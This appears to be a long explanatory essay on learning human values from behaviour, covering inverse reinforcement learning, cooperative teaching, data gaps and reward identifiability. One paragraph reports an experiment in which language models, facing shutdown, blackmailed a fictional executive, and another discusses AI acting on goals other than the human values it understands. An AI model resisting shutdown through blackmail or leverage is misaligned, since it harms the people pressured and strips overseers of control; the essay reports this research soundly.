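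Existing video has gaps that matter for this work. Most of it wasn't filmed with a head-mounted camera, and it often cuts away while people are using their hands. It also doesn't record their exact movements or what they believed at the time. *ZEGO* searches ordinary web video for usable footage, but describes recording new footage with wearable cameras as the main way to build first-person video collections.

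IBTimes UK's *Indian Factory Workers Wear GoPros to Train AI Robots* (2026) describes workers in India who wear cameras while they do jobs such as folding and packing textiles. Some get paid for the recordings, while others say nobody told them the footage would train machines.

Paying someone to film a task for a robot isn't passive observation, because the developers have requested the behaviour. They choose the task, and the worker may perform it more neatly or slowly than usual for the camera. The workers who didn't know what the footage was for supplied data closer to passive observation. They probably folded textiles as they normally would, but only because somebody withheld information they might have wanted before agreeing. A dataset may contain both kinds of recording even if a machine can't distinguish them.

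Even a small amount of requested data can be important. After training a model on the 20,854 hours of general video, Zheng and colleagues added about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, with matching cameras. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration and 100 matching human ones, succeeding 88% of the time. Versions trained on only the large collection or only the small one failed. The newsletter topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that DYNA-2's footage came from data partners and the company's own operation. If so, the million hours are not simply a sample of what people happened to be doing.

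### Is next-word prediction already inverse reinforcement learning?

A language model is first trained to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that this training amounts to a form of IRL, and that every language model therefore contains a reward function that researchers can extract without further training.

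They treat writing as a series of choices. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the policy is the writer's habit of choosing some tokens over others. Assume that writers are noisily rational. If Q(s, a) is the value of adding token a to text s, the probability of choosing it is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

The sum runs over every possible next token a′. This is the rule used for the canteen customer's choice between cake and fruit, with α equal to 1/b. A language model calculates its probabilities with the same formula, from internal scores called *logits*. Training adjusts the logits to make the probabilities fit the text as well as possible. Fitting Q to the writers' choices would be the same problem, so Li and colleagues conclude that the logits can serve as Q.

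Q includes everything that the writer can expect later, so getting the immediate reward means subtracting the value of the new situation. Write V(s) for the overall value of being at text s:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

If s′ is the text after adding token a, the reward for that token is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α log P(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

Adding up the rewards for a whole reply makes almost all the V terms cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

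total reward = α log P(reply | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the hidden reward function ranks those replies by the probability the model assigns them. If one reply has a probability of 2% and another of 1%, and α is 1, the first has a reward 0.69 higher, and the predicted chance that a person would prefer it is two in three.

The derivation is sound, but all its information about values comes from the assumption that people write what they want to write, apart from random errors. Applied to throws of two dice, the same formula would assign a total of seven a value 1.79 higher than a total of twelve, because seven is six times as common, even though dice have no values. The assumption is much more reasonable for writers, who do choose their words, but a common misconception would still score higher than an unfamiliar truth that fits the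 same place in a sentence.

Li and colleagues write that even full knowledge of the expert's policy would not allow anyone to approximate the true reward, because several reward functions lead to the same policy. They prove the narrower result that if the writers are noisily rational and the language model closely matches their probabilities, it will also closely match their preferences between pairs of replies. The possible error grows with the length of the reply. They also prove that training a model to maximise its own hidden reward can reduce the build-up of small mistakes over a long answer, so that the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the answer's length instead of the square of its length. This training helps only once, because the improved model is already optimal for the reward it contains.

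Using the hidden reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, to pick the better of two replies gave the right answer 70.2% of the time on a benchmark called RM-Bench. The best of four reward models that other groups had trained for this purpose scored 70.1%, and random guessing would score 50%. The hidden reward's accuracy was 91.2% on safety questions and 84.7% on chat, but only 53.2% on computer code. On the benchmark's hard pairs it was 49.4%, no better than guessing.

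The "Instruct" in the model's name means that its developers had already trained it to follow instructions, so the 91.2% on safety can't be credited to text that people wrote for other reasons. The reward also changed with the instructions Li and colleagues gave it. It agreed with academic judgements 77% of the time when they asked for academic preferences, but only 30% of the time when they asked for entertainment preferences. That flexibility is useful, but somebody still has to decide which of the many preferences in the text the machine should serve.

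Razin et al. (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found a more basic weakness. They compared rewards calculated from a language model's probabilities with rewards from a separate output layer added to the same kind of model. The probability-based rewards relied more on superficial features of the wording and often did worse on new examples, particularly when the wording changed. This is roughly what one would expect, because the formula gives lower rewards to improbable answers, and a good answer in unusual words is improbable.

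The hidden reward does fairly well by the prediction standard, which here means predicting which reply people will prefer. Some evidence suggests it also meets the task standard, since training a mathematics model on its own hidden reward raised the model's average score on five sets of problems from 33.0% to 38.8%. But most textbooks agree on the right answers in mathematics, so text about it comes unusually close to meeting the assumption that writers are competent.

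### Ten million choices

Psychology experiments provide a cleaner record of human choice than web video or text. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), published in Nature, Marcel Binz and colleagues collected the results of 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment in ordinary language, including the instructions, the options and what each person chose. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict the choices, and called the result Centaur.

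Centaur predicted the behaviour of people who weren't in its training data more accurately than the specialised models psychologists built for individual experiments. In one well-known experiment, people choose between spaceships to look for treasure on other planets. Centaur still predicted choices well when the spaceships were replaced with magic carpets. It also did well on some entirely new kinds of task.

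This is very strong evidence by the prediction standard, but it has little bearing on the others. Many of the experiments were designed to study strange behaviour, such as misjudging odds or sticking with an option that has stopped giving rewards. Centaur has to predict these choices as well as the sensible ones, and it is scored the same way on both. If it predicts that someone will take a bad bet, we can't tell from the prediction whether the person enjoys risk or has miscalculated. In the earlier notation, Centaur is an excellent model of π, but no one has identified a separate p or R inside it.

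The record is also much more helpful than a passive one, because the experimenters decided what people could choose and wrote down what they had told the participants. A camera in a canteen doesn't record which options people had or what they had been told. The click records companies use to predict what people will watch next are far larger, but they also lack this information.

### Did language models make value learning easy?

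Before language models, people who worried about value learning often gave examples of a machine that would pursue a badly written goal with terrible results. If you now ask a chatbot whether it would be all right to get an elderly woman out of a burning house by blowing up the house, it will explain that she needs to survive. People have disputed for several years whether this shows that the problem was easier than feared.

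In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), AI forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people can, and that people could get these judgments simply by asking it. Earlier writers had treated building a function that could do this as a major part of the difficulty of making AI safe, so Barnett saw GPT-4's ability as good news, but didn't claim that it solved the whole problem.

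Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those earlier writers, replied that the argument had always been that it would be hard to make a capable machine share people's goals, not that the machine would fail to understand them. A machine could know that people value the woman's life and still act on some other goal.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Barnett's is about whether a usable description of human values exists outside people's heads, and Yudkowsky's is about what a machine does once it has one. On the first question, language models have made a lot of progress since Russell wanted to imitate an insect. But they didn't learn from behaviour alone, because text also contains people's judgements, as Russell saw. If the canteen customer writes in a diary that they regretted the cake all afternoon, a model can learn that the choice was a mistake, which it couldn't learn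 from the sequence of lunches.

This helps because people's writing includes their own normative assumptions. The diary still isn't fully reliable, since someone might claim to regret the cake to sound disciplined. A machine that gives more weight to diaries than to what people eat for lunch relies on an assumption about what counts as evidence of a preference, even if most people would make the same one.

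Another reason modern chatbots are poor evidence about passive observation is that developers now generally train them, in some form, on people's ratings of their answers. GPT-4, for example, had this training after it had learned from text. Part of what looks like moral knowledge absorbed from the internet may therefore come from ratings that people gave deliberately. Running Li and colleagues' safety comparison on a model that had never had such training could help to settle how much.

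Experiments have also shown that a model can state a value and then act against it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 leading language models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials, and models from other companies often did so too. Some models acknowledged in their written reasoning that blackmail was unethical, but knowing this did not stop them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so these rates don't measure how often models would do anything similar in ordinary use.

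Knowledge that is good enough for conversation may also be too rough to serve as a target. GPT-6.1 Sol can explain why a robot shouldn't knock over a bookshelf, yet it missed about three-quarters of the setbacks in Liang and colleagues' videos when it watched them in sequence. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on its own hidden reward could amplify biases from its training data, because it would reward itself for falsehoods that fit the patterns it had learned. They trained their mathematics model with a penalty for moving too far from where it started, a common precaution against a model earning high rewards without doing the task well. Ambitious value learning would need a reward that stayed good without that penalty, and none of these experiments with video, text or choices has produced one.

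## What is lost when the behaviour was not produced to teach?

These records may be a poor source of values partly because hardly anyone in them was trying to explain what they wanted. A person who opens a drawer on film usually just wants something out of it. If they were teaching, they might open it differently to make their purpose clearer, and they might also show the learner things that a camera would otherwise miss. Without that help, the learner has only a recording that leaves out some of what the person did and most of what they were thinking.

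### Giving up a little reward to teach

Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach a robot to make one. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that a good teacher would also show the robot where to find more coffee and what to do if the pot has stood on the hotplate too long, neither of which comes up most mornings. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it doesn't account for teaching.

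*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* treats the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, which depends on a hidden quantity, θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it tries to get them some rather than coming to want coffee itself. Because both players receive more reward when the robot is better informed, the human has a reason to teach it, even if that means giving up some reward to do so.

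In the simplest example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 and a staple is worth 1 − θ = 0.51. Someone who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects people to ignore it can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so it uses the average of those possibilities, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1.00, the robot infers that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth about 4.1 more.

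Making two staples yields a total value of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each yields 51. Making one of each to teach the robot is therefore the best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A passive observer who sees that person make two staples can't tell whether they strongly prefer staples or hardly care.

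Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' navigation example has the same structure. A person steers a robot from the middle of a map that has two areas of high reward, one better than the other. The robot later starts at a random point and has to act alone. The best path for the demonstrator goes straight to the better area and stays there. The robot learns from this path where the highest reward is but little else, which is unhelpful if it later starts next to the other area. The best teaching path visits both areas. It collects less reward during the demonstration, but the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map ends up much more accurate.

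To find such paths, the researchers maximised

reward of the path − η × (mismatch)²

The mismatch is the difference between the mix of places the path visits and the average mix the robot would expect from someone with those preferences. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to reduce the mismatch. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, a robot that learned from these paths had lower regret than one that learned from the demonstrator's best paths.

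Regret was also lowest when the robot expected a moderate amount of error from the demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from any path, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a much faster way to solve these games. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human's best strategy again involved teaching. Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022), in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, also got substantially better results when an artificial tutor taught and an artificial learner expected to be taught. But all these teachers were simulated, so the results show what a good teacher should do,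 not whether people do it.

### Do people teach like this?

Ho and colleagues tested this in two online experiments. In the first, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid some of them for reaching the right goal and others for how well a partner did after watching their moves. Often two routes to the goal were equally short, but one left it unclear for longer which goal the person was heading for. People showing their partner the goal took the clearer route an average of 1.8 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for people only trying to reach it.

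The second experiment, with 58 people, was closer to learning values. Reaching a yellow tile earned ten points. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or lose the player two points, and the demonstrators knew which. Someone who only wants the ten points can cross the white tiles and reveal nothing about the orange ones. People who were teaching took detours to step on safe coloured tiles, and often looped between them. On average, they returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people who weren't teaching, and they didn't win significantly fewer points.

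A standard IRL algorithm then inferred the values of the colours more accurately from the teachers, although it did not treat their behaviour as teaching. However, Ho and colleagues had restricted the algorithm so that no coloured tile could be worth more than zero. This prevented it from inferring that people who walked in circles on orange tiles enjoyed them, a mistake that a system learning from ordinary video could make.

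Human learners also benefit when the behaviour is meant to teach. In a later study, *Communication in Action* (2020), Ho, Cushman and colleagues showed new participants recordings of people either doing the coloured-tile task or teaching it. Watching a teacher raised the odds of judging a colour correctly by about half, while telling observers that the person was trying to communicate raised the odds by only 14%.

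Another experiment in that study used tiles that might let the player jump over the next square. Some teachers tried to jump over dangerous squares, risking a penalty to show that they expected the jump to work. Watching a teacher more than doubled observers' odds of answering correctly, and telling them that the player was teaching made no detectable difference.

This suggests that most of the benefit comes from what teachers do, and that better inference from ordinary behaviour can't fully replace teaching. If the quickest route never goes near an orange tile, no inference method can determine from that route whether orange tiles are safe.

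Interpretation can matter more when an action is puzzling. Ho and colleagues discuss a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which four-year-olds saw an adult put a magnetic block on some paperclips. The children investigated the block more if the adult first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult just put it there, on purpose or by accident.

People aren't automatically good at teaching machines, though. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, asked 20 novices to demonstrate how to pick up a block, and trained a robot separately on each person's 30 demonstrations. Every demonstration succeeded, but the robots succeeded in only about 15% of their attempts. Half the novices then practised with a headset that showed them which path, grip and speed to use. When they demonstrated the task again without this guidance, their robots succeeded 75% of the time. Robots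 trained by the novices who had practised without guidance still succeeded only 15% of the time.

The training taught people to move consistently, which they would have no reason to do when picking up a block for their own purposes. In simulation, varying only the path, grip or timing of successful demonstrations cut the robots' success rate by an average of 70 percentage points. The experiment shows that a record of successful behaviour can be poor training material for a particular learner. But these robots were learning a skill rather than a preference, and a system trained on a million hours of video might cope far better with variety than one trained on 30 demonstrations.

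### Mistaking a walk for a lesson

A machine may not know whether a person in a recording was teaching or just going about ordinary life. It can take a *literal* view, assuming that the person only wanted the result, or a *pedagogic* view, assuming that they chose their actions to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, investigated which assumption is worse when it is wrong.

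In one example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and has to work out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching uses each route half the time, because both are equally good, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both people keep to the pavement.

Now the robot sees someone on the pavement. If it started with even odds, the literal view gives

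P(grass forbidden) = 1 / (1 + ½) = ⅔

The pedagogic view gives a probability of 1 that the person could not use the grass, because a teacher would have used it if they could. The literal robot learns less than it could have if the person was teaching, while the pedagogic robot assigns probability 1 on weak evidence if the person was just walking home.

Milli and Dragan proved a general ranking. If U is the payoff that the human and the robot share, then

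U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, pedagogic robot)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher would. The third holds because the literal robot responds as well as possible to a non-teacher. So wrongly assuming that someone is teaching never leads to a better result than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

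This comparison slightly favours the literal robot, because that robot makes its mistake with the more helpful human, the one who is trying to teach. A machine learning from existing records can't choose who is in them, so the two robots need to be compared on the same people. Milli and Dragan did this with the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. When people were just doing the task, the literal robot inferred the reward function more accurately than the robot that assumes people are teaching. It also did slightly better when people were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

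Part of the reason is that many people who had been told to teach didn't do it as the pedagogic model predicted. That model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot had done even worse with real people, so those people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

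Giving the robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help. Milli and Dragan proved that a better predictor can even be worse at inferring what people want. Their proof uses nine cases, which can be pictured as nine people crossing a park. Three don't mind walking on grass, and two of them cross it while the third takes the path. The other six do mind, and two of them take the path while four go round by the road.

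Model A predicts exactly these proportions. Model B is right about the first group but predicts that two-thirds of the second group will take the path. The observed behaviour is four times as likely under model A. But if the machine assumes that the groups are equally large, model A gives an even chance that a person seen on the path minds grass, while model B gives a two-thirds chance, which is the true proportion.

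Model B does better here because its error happens to cancel out the machine's error in the group sizes. With the right group sizes, model A would be better at both jobs. But real models of people usually contain several errors, so better prediction alone is not good evidence that a machine has a better estimate of what people want.

Repetition can sometimes make up for the lack of a teacher. Someone who is allowed on the grass and doesn't care which way they go has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping to the pavement on ten walks in a row. A literal robot that saw ten such walks could therefore be almost as confident as one that had received a lesson. But repetition helps only when people keep facing a choice in circumstances that reveal something new. In the navigation example, a demonstrator who always starts from the middle of the map will go to the same area in the thousandth recording as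 in the first.

### Reflexes, closed cafés and dull days

Ordinary behaviour is harder to interpret because the record of it is incomplete. Steinhardt and Evans describe how a machine can be wrong about what a person did, knew or was planning.

IRL normally starts from a list of situations and the action a person took in each, which video doesn't provide. In footage of two pilots flying a plane, a machine would have to notice that one had nudged a control or nodded to the other. In *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video*, McCarthy, Tan and colleagues (2024) add that video lacks information about force and touch, and doesn't distinguish changes a person caused from changes that would have happened anyway. If the cockpit door swings shut behind a pilot, the pilot may have pushed it or the plane may have tilted.

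Suppose someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. The blow may or may not be evidence of the pilot's values, depending on what happened in the pilot's mind beforehand, which the machine can't observe. If it relies on standard software that labels the action "hitting", it will treat a reflex as a choice. The machine can also be wrong about which actions were possible. If the radio was dead and the machine has no data showing this, the pilot's failure to call for help may look like a preference for handling things alone.

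Wrong assumptions about what people know can reverse the conclusion drawn from their behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has already closed. A machine that assumes people know everything relevant would infer that this person wanted a walk.

To see how much the assumption matters, suppose that coffee and a walk start out as equally likely motives. Someone who wants a walk goes that way 10% of the time, and someone who wants coffee but knows the café is closed goes that way 1% of the time. Given the footage, a walk is then ten times as likely as coffee to be the motive. Now suppose the machine assigns a 30% chance to the person not knowing the café was closed, in which case someone who wanted coffee would go that way 80% of the time. The overall probability that someone who wants coffee goes that way rises to about 25%, and the same footage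 makes coffee about two and a half times as likely as a walk.

Other behaviour is harder to interpret. Someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill or may want its side effects. A machine could mistakenly infer that a person who keeps forgetting their password enjoys resetting it.

The record may also omit the fact that explains an action. The forum post *Data for IRL* describes a simulated agent that fetches a key from one corner and then opens a chest in another. When the data didn't show whether the agent had the key, a common IRL algorithm inferred a reward somewhere along the route. A more sophisticated version did much better in this case, but neither can recover missing facts in general.

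The hardest loss to notice is information about people's plans. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model based on the assumption that they enjoy boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the plan could be right every day, but two mistakes about the details would reduce its score to 98% and make it look worse. If somebody then offers the person a shortcut to the goal, the first model will wrongly predict that they will turn it down and carry on with the boring task.

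Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a finer measure of accuracy would reveal the mistake. Researchers often score a prediction by the probability it gave to what happened, with a penalty of −ln(probability). If the first machine gives a 99% chance of boring work every day, its penalties add up to about 1.0 for the first 99 days and 4.6 for the last, for a total of 5.6. A machine that accounts for the plan and gives a 98% chance to what happens each day has a total penalty of 2.0. Its total would still be lower than the first machine's at 95%, but not at 94%.

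So a finer score helps if the better explanation is also fairly accurate about everyday details. Steinhardt and Evans were doubtful, because for years the best programs for predicting the next word did not use the tree-like structure that linguists find in sentences. That example is less discouraging now, because today's language models have learned to follow plots and arguments over many pages by training on enough text, without having grammar trees built in.

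### A hundred people for a day, or one for a hundred days

If a recording of a student leaves out the exam, no way of scoring the data can show that the studying was for it. Suppose a camera films 100 people in a university for one day each, and 99 of them study while one sits an exam. They may all be following the same plan, filmed at different stages, or 99 may like reading and one may like exams. A million more one-day films would show the same proportions, so they wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Following a single student for all 100 days would show the studying leading to the exam.

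Economists call records of the same people over time *panel data*, and records of different people at each point in time *repeated cross-sections*. Most behavioural data, like opinion polls, is cross-sectional. Even a single person's plan can be ambiguous if the record is short. In an example from *Data for IRL*, a short stretch of someone's route across a grid was consistent with six different destinations.

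Companies like Google and Facebook have long records of individuals, but with systematic gaps. The records can document the steps towards a goal much better than the goal itself. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. The company is likely to have a record of the reading, but less likely to have one of the student taking the exam, passing the course and getting an internship as a result.

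### Who decides what to record?

Gaps like these are not random, and people create many of them by choosing what to film and post. Suppose the canteen customers choose cake 70% of the time, and post a picture of 10% of their cakes but only 2% of their fruit. Cake will then appear in 92% of the pictures. With the choice rule used earlier, the true record gives a preference for cake of 0.85, but the pictures give

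0.85 + ln(10%/2%) ≈ 2.46

The habit of posting distorts the estimate just as temptation did at the counter, and more pictures wouldn't correct it.

People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied this *reporting bias* in picture captions. Someone is more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to mention that it shows 37 people standing behind a field. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only about 0.1% of captions in LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, describe where things are in relation to each other. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

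The models tested were poor at reasoning about things that captions usually leave out, such as counts and spatial relations, unless their training had specifically covered them. Using more data or larger models didn't solve the problem, because collecting more captions doesn't change people's reasons for leaving things out. Instructing people to include the missing information helped, but that is no longer passive observation.

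Kamath and colleagues studied captions rather than values, but the same habit of leaving out the obvious could hide the preferences that people share most widely. They cite earlier research suggesting that "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe", and people rarely write that they want to keep breathing. Physical evidence can fill some of these gaps, as Russell's carpets and vases do.

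People can also act differently when they are being recorded. In Milli and Dragan's model, a teacher values each action for its ordinary reward plus κ times how much it increases the learner's confidence in the truth. Replacing "the truth" with "a flattering story" gives a formula for someone performing for an audience. A spotless kitchen in a popular video may reveal more about how its owner wants to be seen than about how much they care about cleanliness. Ho and colleagues' experiments demonstrate that people act differently when somebody else will watch and they have a reason to influence what that person concludes, though the experiments don't measure showing off.

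Some people's lives barely appear in the record. Steinhardt and Evans note that many people have limited computer skills, and that clicks are a poor guide to what anyone wants from physical activities. *Data for IRL* contrasts a Silicon Valley programmer with an Indian farmer, and warns against relying on social media just because it is easy to collect. A commenter on the post thought that people's poor planning and limited knowledge were more fundamental obstacles, and its author agreed. That seems right in theory, since somebody could record the farmer. Until somebody does, a machine will have to use the behaviour of people who post more to guess what farmers want.

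### What better records could fix

Ordinary behaviour does have an advantage over lessons, because people haven't arranged it for a learner. A cook teaching a novice exaggerates the hand-washing, so a machine that took the lesson literally would overestimate how much time the cook normally thinks hygiene is worth. It could learn more about that trade-off from footage of the same cook making dinner in a hurry, unaware that anyone would study it.

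Better equipment would also close many of the gaps. Gloves with pressure sensors could record force, glasses that track eye movements could show whether a customer had looked at the fruit, and a record lasting several years would include the exam as well as the studying. In a note introducing Steinhardt and Evans's essay, Rohin Shah points out that having only short records of each person wouldn't matter if we knew their entire policy. But people would notice such thorough recording and might start to perform for it, unless nobody told them about it. Some of the Indian textile workers complained that they hadn't been told about the recording.

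Even perfect equipment would not be enough to determine whether the pilot's blow was a choice. A brain scan might help, but only after someone had made a normative assumption about which mental processes make a movement a choice.

False beliefs would also remain a problem when nothing corrects them. The person who found the café closed will probably go earlier next time, which reveals that they wanted coffee. But someone who takes a useless pill every day because they believe it works may behave exactly like someone who takes it because they enjoy a side effect, as long as neither learns anything new about the pill.

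A record of behaviour also cannot include choices that nobody has faced. If a careful person never leaves a coffee pot on the hotplate, a robot could watch them make every cup without learning what they would want it to do about a pot left there. A teacher can show the robot what to do before this happens.

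## If people chose rationally, would unlimited data reveal their preferences?

Suppose cameras have recorded the canteen customer without a gap, for long enough to determine their complete policy. Suppose also that the customer knows what each dessert will lead to, plans ahead and always picks whatever is best for them. Their choices still follow the noisily rational rule, and the randomness has the economists' explanation. Even then, many reward functions fit the policy exactly. Some of them differ only in ways that never affect a decision, but others would lead a machine to bring the wrong dessert as soon as the canteen changed.

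### Zeros, units and a maze

A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers have known this since Ng and Russell's early work on IRL. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that watching the person in more places never rules out this reward function. Under the noisily rational rule, the customer's choices do rule it out, because a customer with no preferences would take cake on half of all days, not 70%.

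Behaviour also doesn't depend on the units or the starting point of the reward scale. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same optimal choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh call both this ambiguity and the one created by the zero function *representational unidentifiability*, and consider it superficial. They would accept any rescaled or shifted version of the right answer, and would not count it as a failure if an algorithm misjudged someone who is indifferent to everything, since that person might behave like anybody else.

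That is reasonable if the machine only has to make decisions for one person. But adding 100 to every reward changes no choice, so the record can't show how well off the customer is. And if two customers want the last slice of cake, their separate choices don't reveal which of them wants it more, because each person's rewards have their own units.

Amin and Singh's other category, *experimental unidentifiability*, covers reward functions that produce the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. An *environment* here means everything except the reward function, including the available actions and what they lead to. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which some of the shortest paths cross. Its routes are the same in both cases. If somebody adds walls that put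 x at least 11 steps away and leave y within four, an agent that also values y may go to y instead.

### Better fruit or a better afternoon?

The same problem arises whenever an action has both an immediate reward and later effects. Suppose that cake makes the customer sluggish all afternoon, while fruit leaves them alert. The customer's *discount factor*, γ, is 0.9, which means that a reward one step later counts for 90% as much as the same reward now. Here are two explanations of what the customer wants:

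| | They want to be alert | They just like fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Eating cake | 2 | 2 |
| Eating fruit | 1 | 2.8 |
| An alert afternoon | 2 | 0 |
| A sluggish afternoon | 0 | 0 |

If the customer wants to be alert, fruit is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 at lunchtime and cake is worth 2. If they just like fruit, the values are the same. With b fixed at 1, the customer takes fruit on 69% of days in both cases, so we can't tell which explanation is right however many lunches we observe.

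These are two of infinitely many possibilities. Rawat and Rust give the general formula, which computer scientists call *potential-based reward shaping*:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (average of h over the situations that may come next) − h(s)

The function h can assign any number to each situation. The formula adds a bonus to an action based on the situation it leads to, then subtracts that bonus when the person gets there. In the example, h is 2 for an alert afternoon and 0 for every other situation. Fruit gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The alert afternoon loses 2, which is worth 1.8 at lunchtime, so the two changes cancel out.

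Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the behaviour of a noisily rational person in a single known environment determines their rewards except for one free number per situation. For example, with 1,000 situations and two actions in each, there are 2,000 rewards to find. The person's choice probabilities supply only 1,000 independent numbers, because the probabilities of the two actions in each situation must add up to one. The other 1,000 numbers can take any values.

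Suppose the canteen now serves strong coffee with the cake, so that everyone is alert in the afternoon. A customer who wants to be alert should switch to cake, now worth 3.8 to them against 2.8 for fruit, while one who just likes fruit should stick with it. A machine that chose the wrong explanation would have predicted every earlier lunch perfectly, but would now bring the wrong dessert.

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping doesn't change the best behaviour in any environment, which gave it a reputation for being harmless. But their bonus depends on which situation the person actually reaches. Cake with coffee would earn it too, since it also leads to an alert afternoon. A machine that credits the bonus to the fruit itself would get this wrong, and the old record wouldn't reveal the mistake, because alert afternoons had only ever followed fruit.

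A perfect fit proves little, as an extreme case shows. Rawat and Rust point out that a machine can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, which here gives −0.37 for fruit and −1.17 for cake. These rewards fit the policy exactly, and imply that the customer never has any reason to think about the future. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume this kind of short-sightedness.

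### Patience or a bigger prize

So far we have assumed that the machine is given how much the customer discounts the future. Without that information, it can be unable to distinguish patience from a strong desire. Suppose someone takes an evening course that requires effort now, equivalent to a loss of 60, and benefits them a year later. They may be patient, with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 and a benefit of 100, or impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 and a benefit of 180. The benefit is worth 90 today in both cases, so the patient and the impatient person are equally likely to enrol.

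If the college changes the course so that the benefit arrives after two years, the benefit is worth 81 today to the patient person, who should still enrol, but only 45 to the impatient one, who should not. The economists Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that this problem is general. As *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts, choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from current payoffs unless the researcher restricts what the preferences can be.

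### A second canteen

Seeing the same customer in another canteen can settle the question. Suppose they also eat at the canteen that serves strong coffee, where they take fruit on only 27% of days. Their log-odds of choosing fruit are 0.8 in the first canteen and −1 in the second. In the second canteen, everyone is alert after lunch whatever they eat, so the −1 must come from taste alone, and the customer likes cake better by 1. The difference of 1.8 between the canteens is what alertness is worth to the customer at lunchtime. Dividing it by 0.9 gives 2, as in the first explanation.

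Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a noisily rational person acts in two sufficiently different environments, their two policies determine the reward function up to a constant. The same is true of the policies of two people in one environment who share a reward function but have different, known discount factors, if their actions have varied enough effects. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for both cases. With n situations, there are 2n unknown values, one per situation for each policy, and the equations must determine all but one of them, which corresponds to the harmless constant.

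These results support the hope that varied records will rule out wrong explanations. Under these assumptions, two environments can be enough, and the existing record covers far more than two, including many canteens, towns and jobs.

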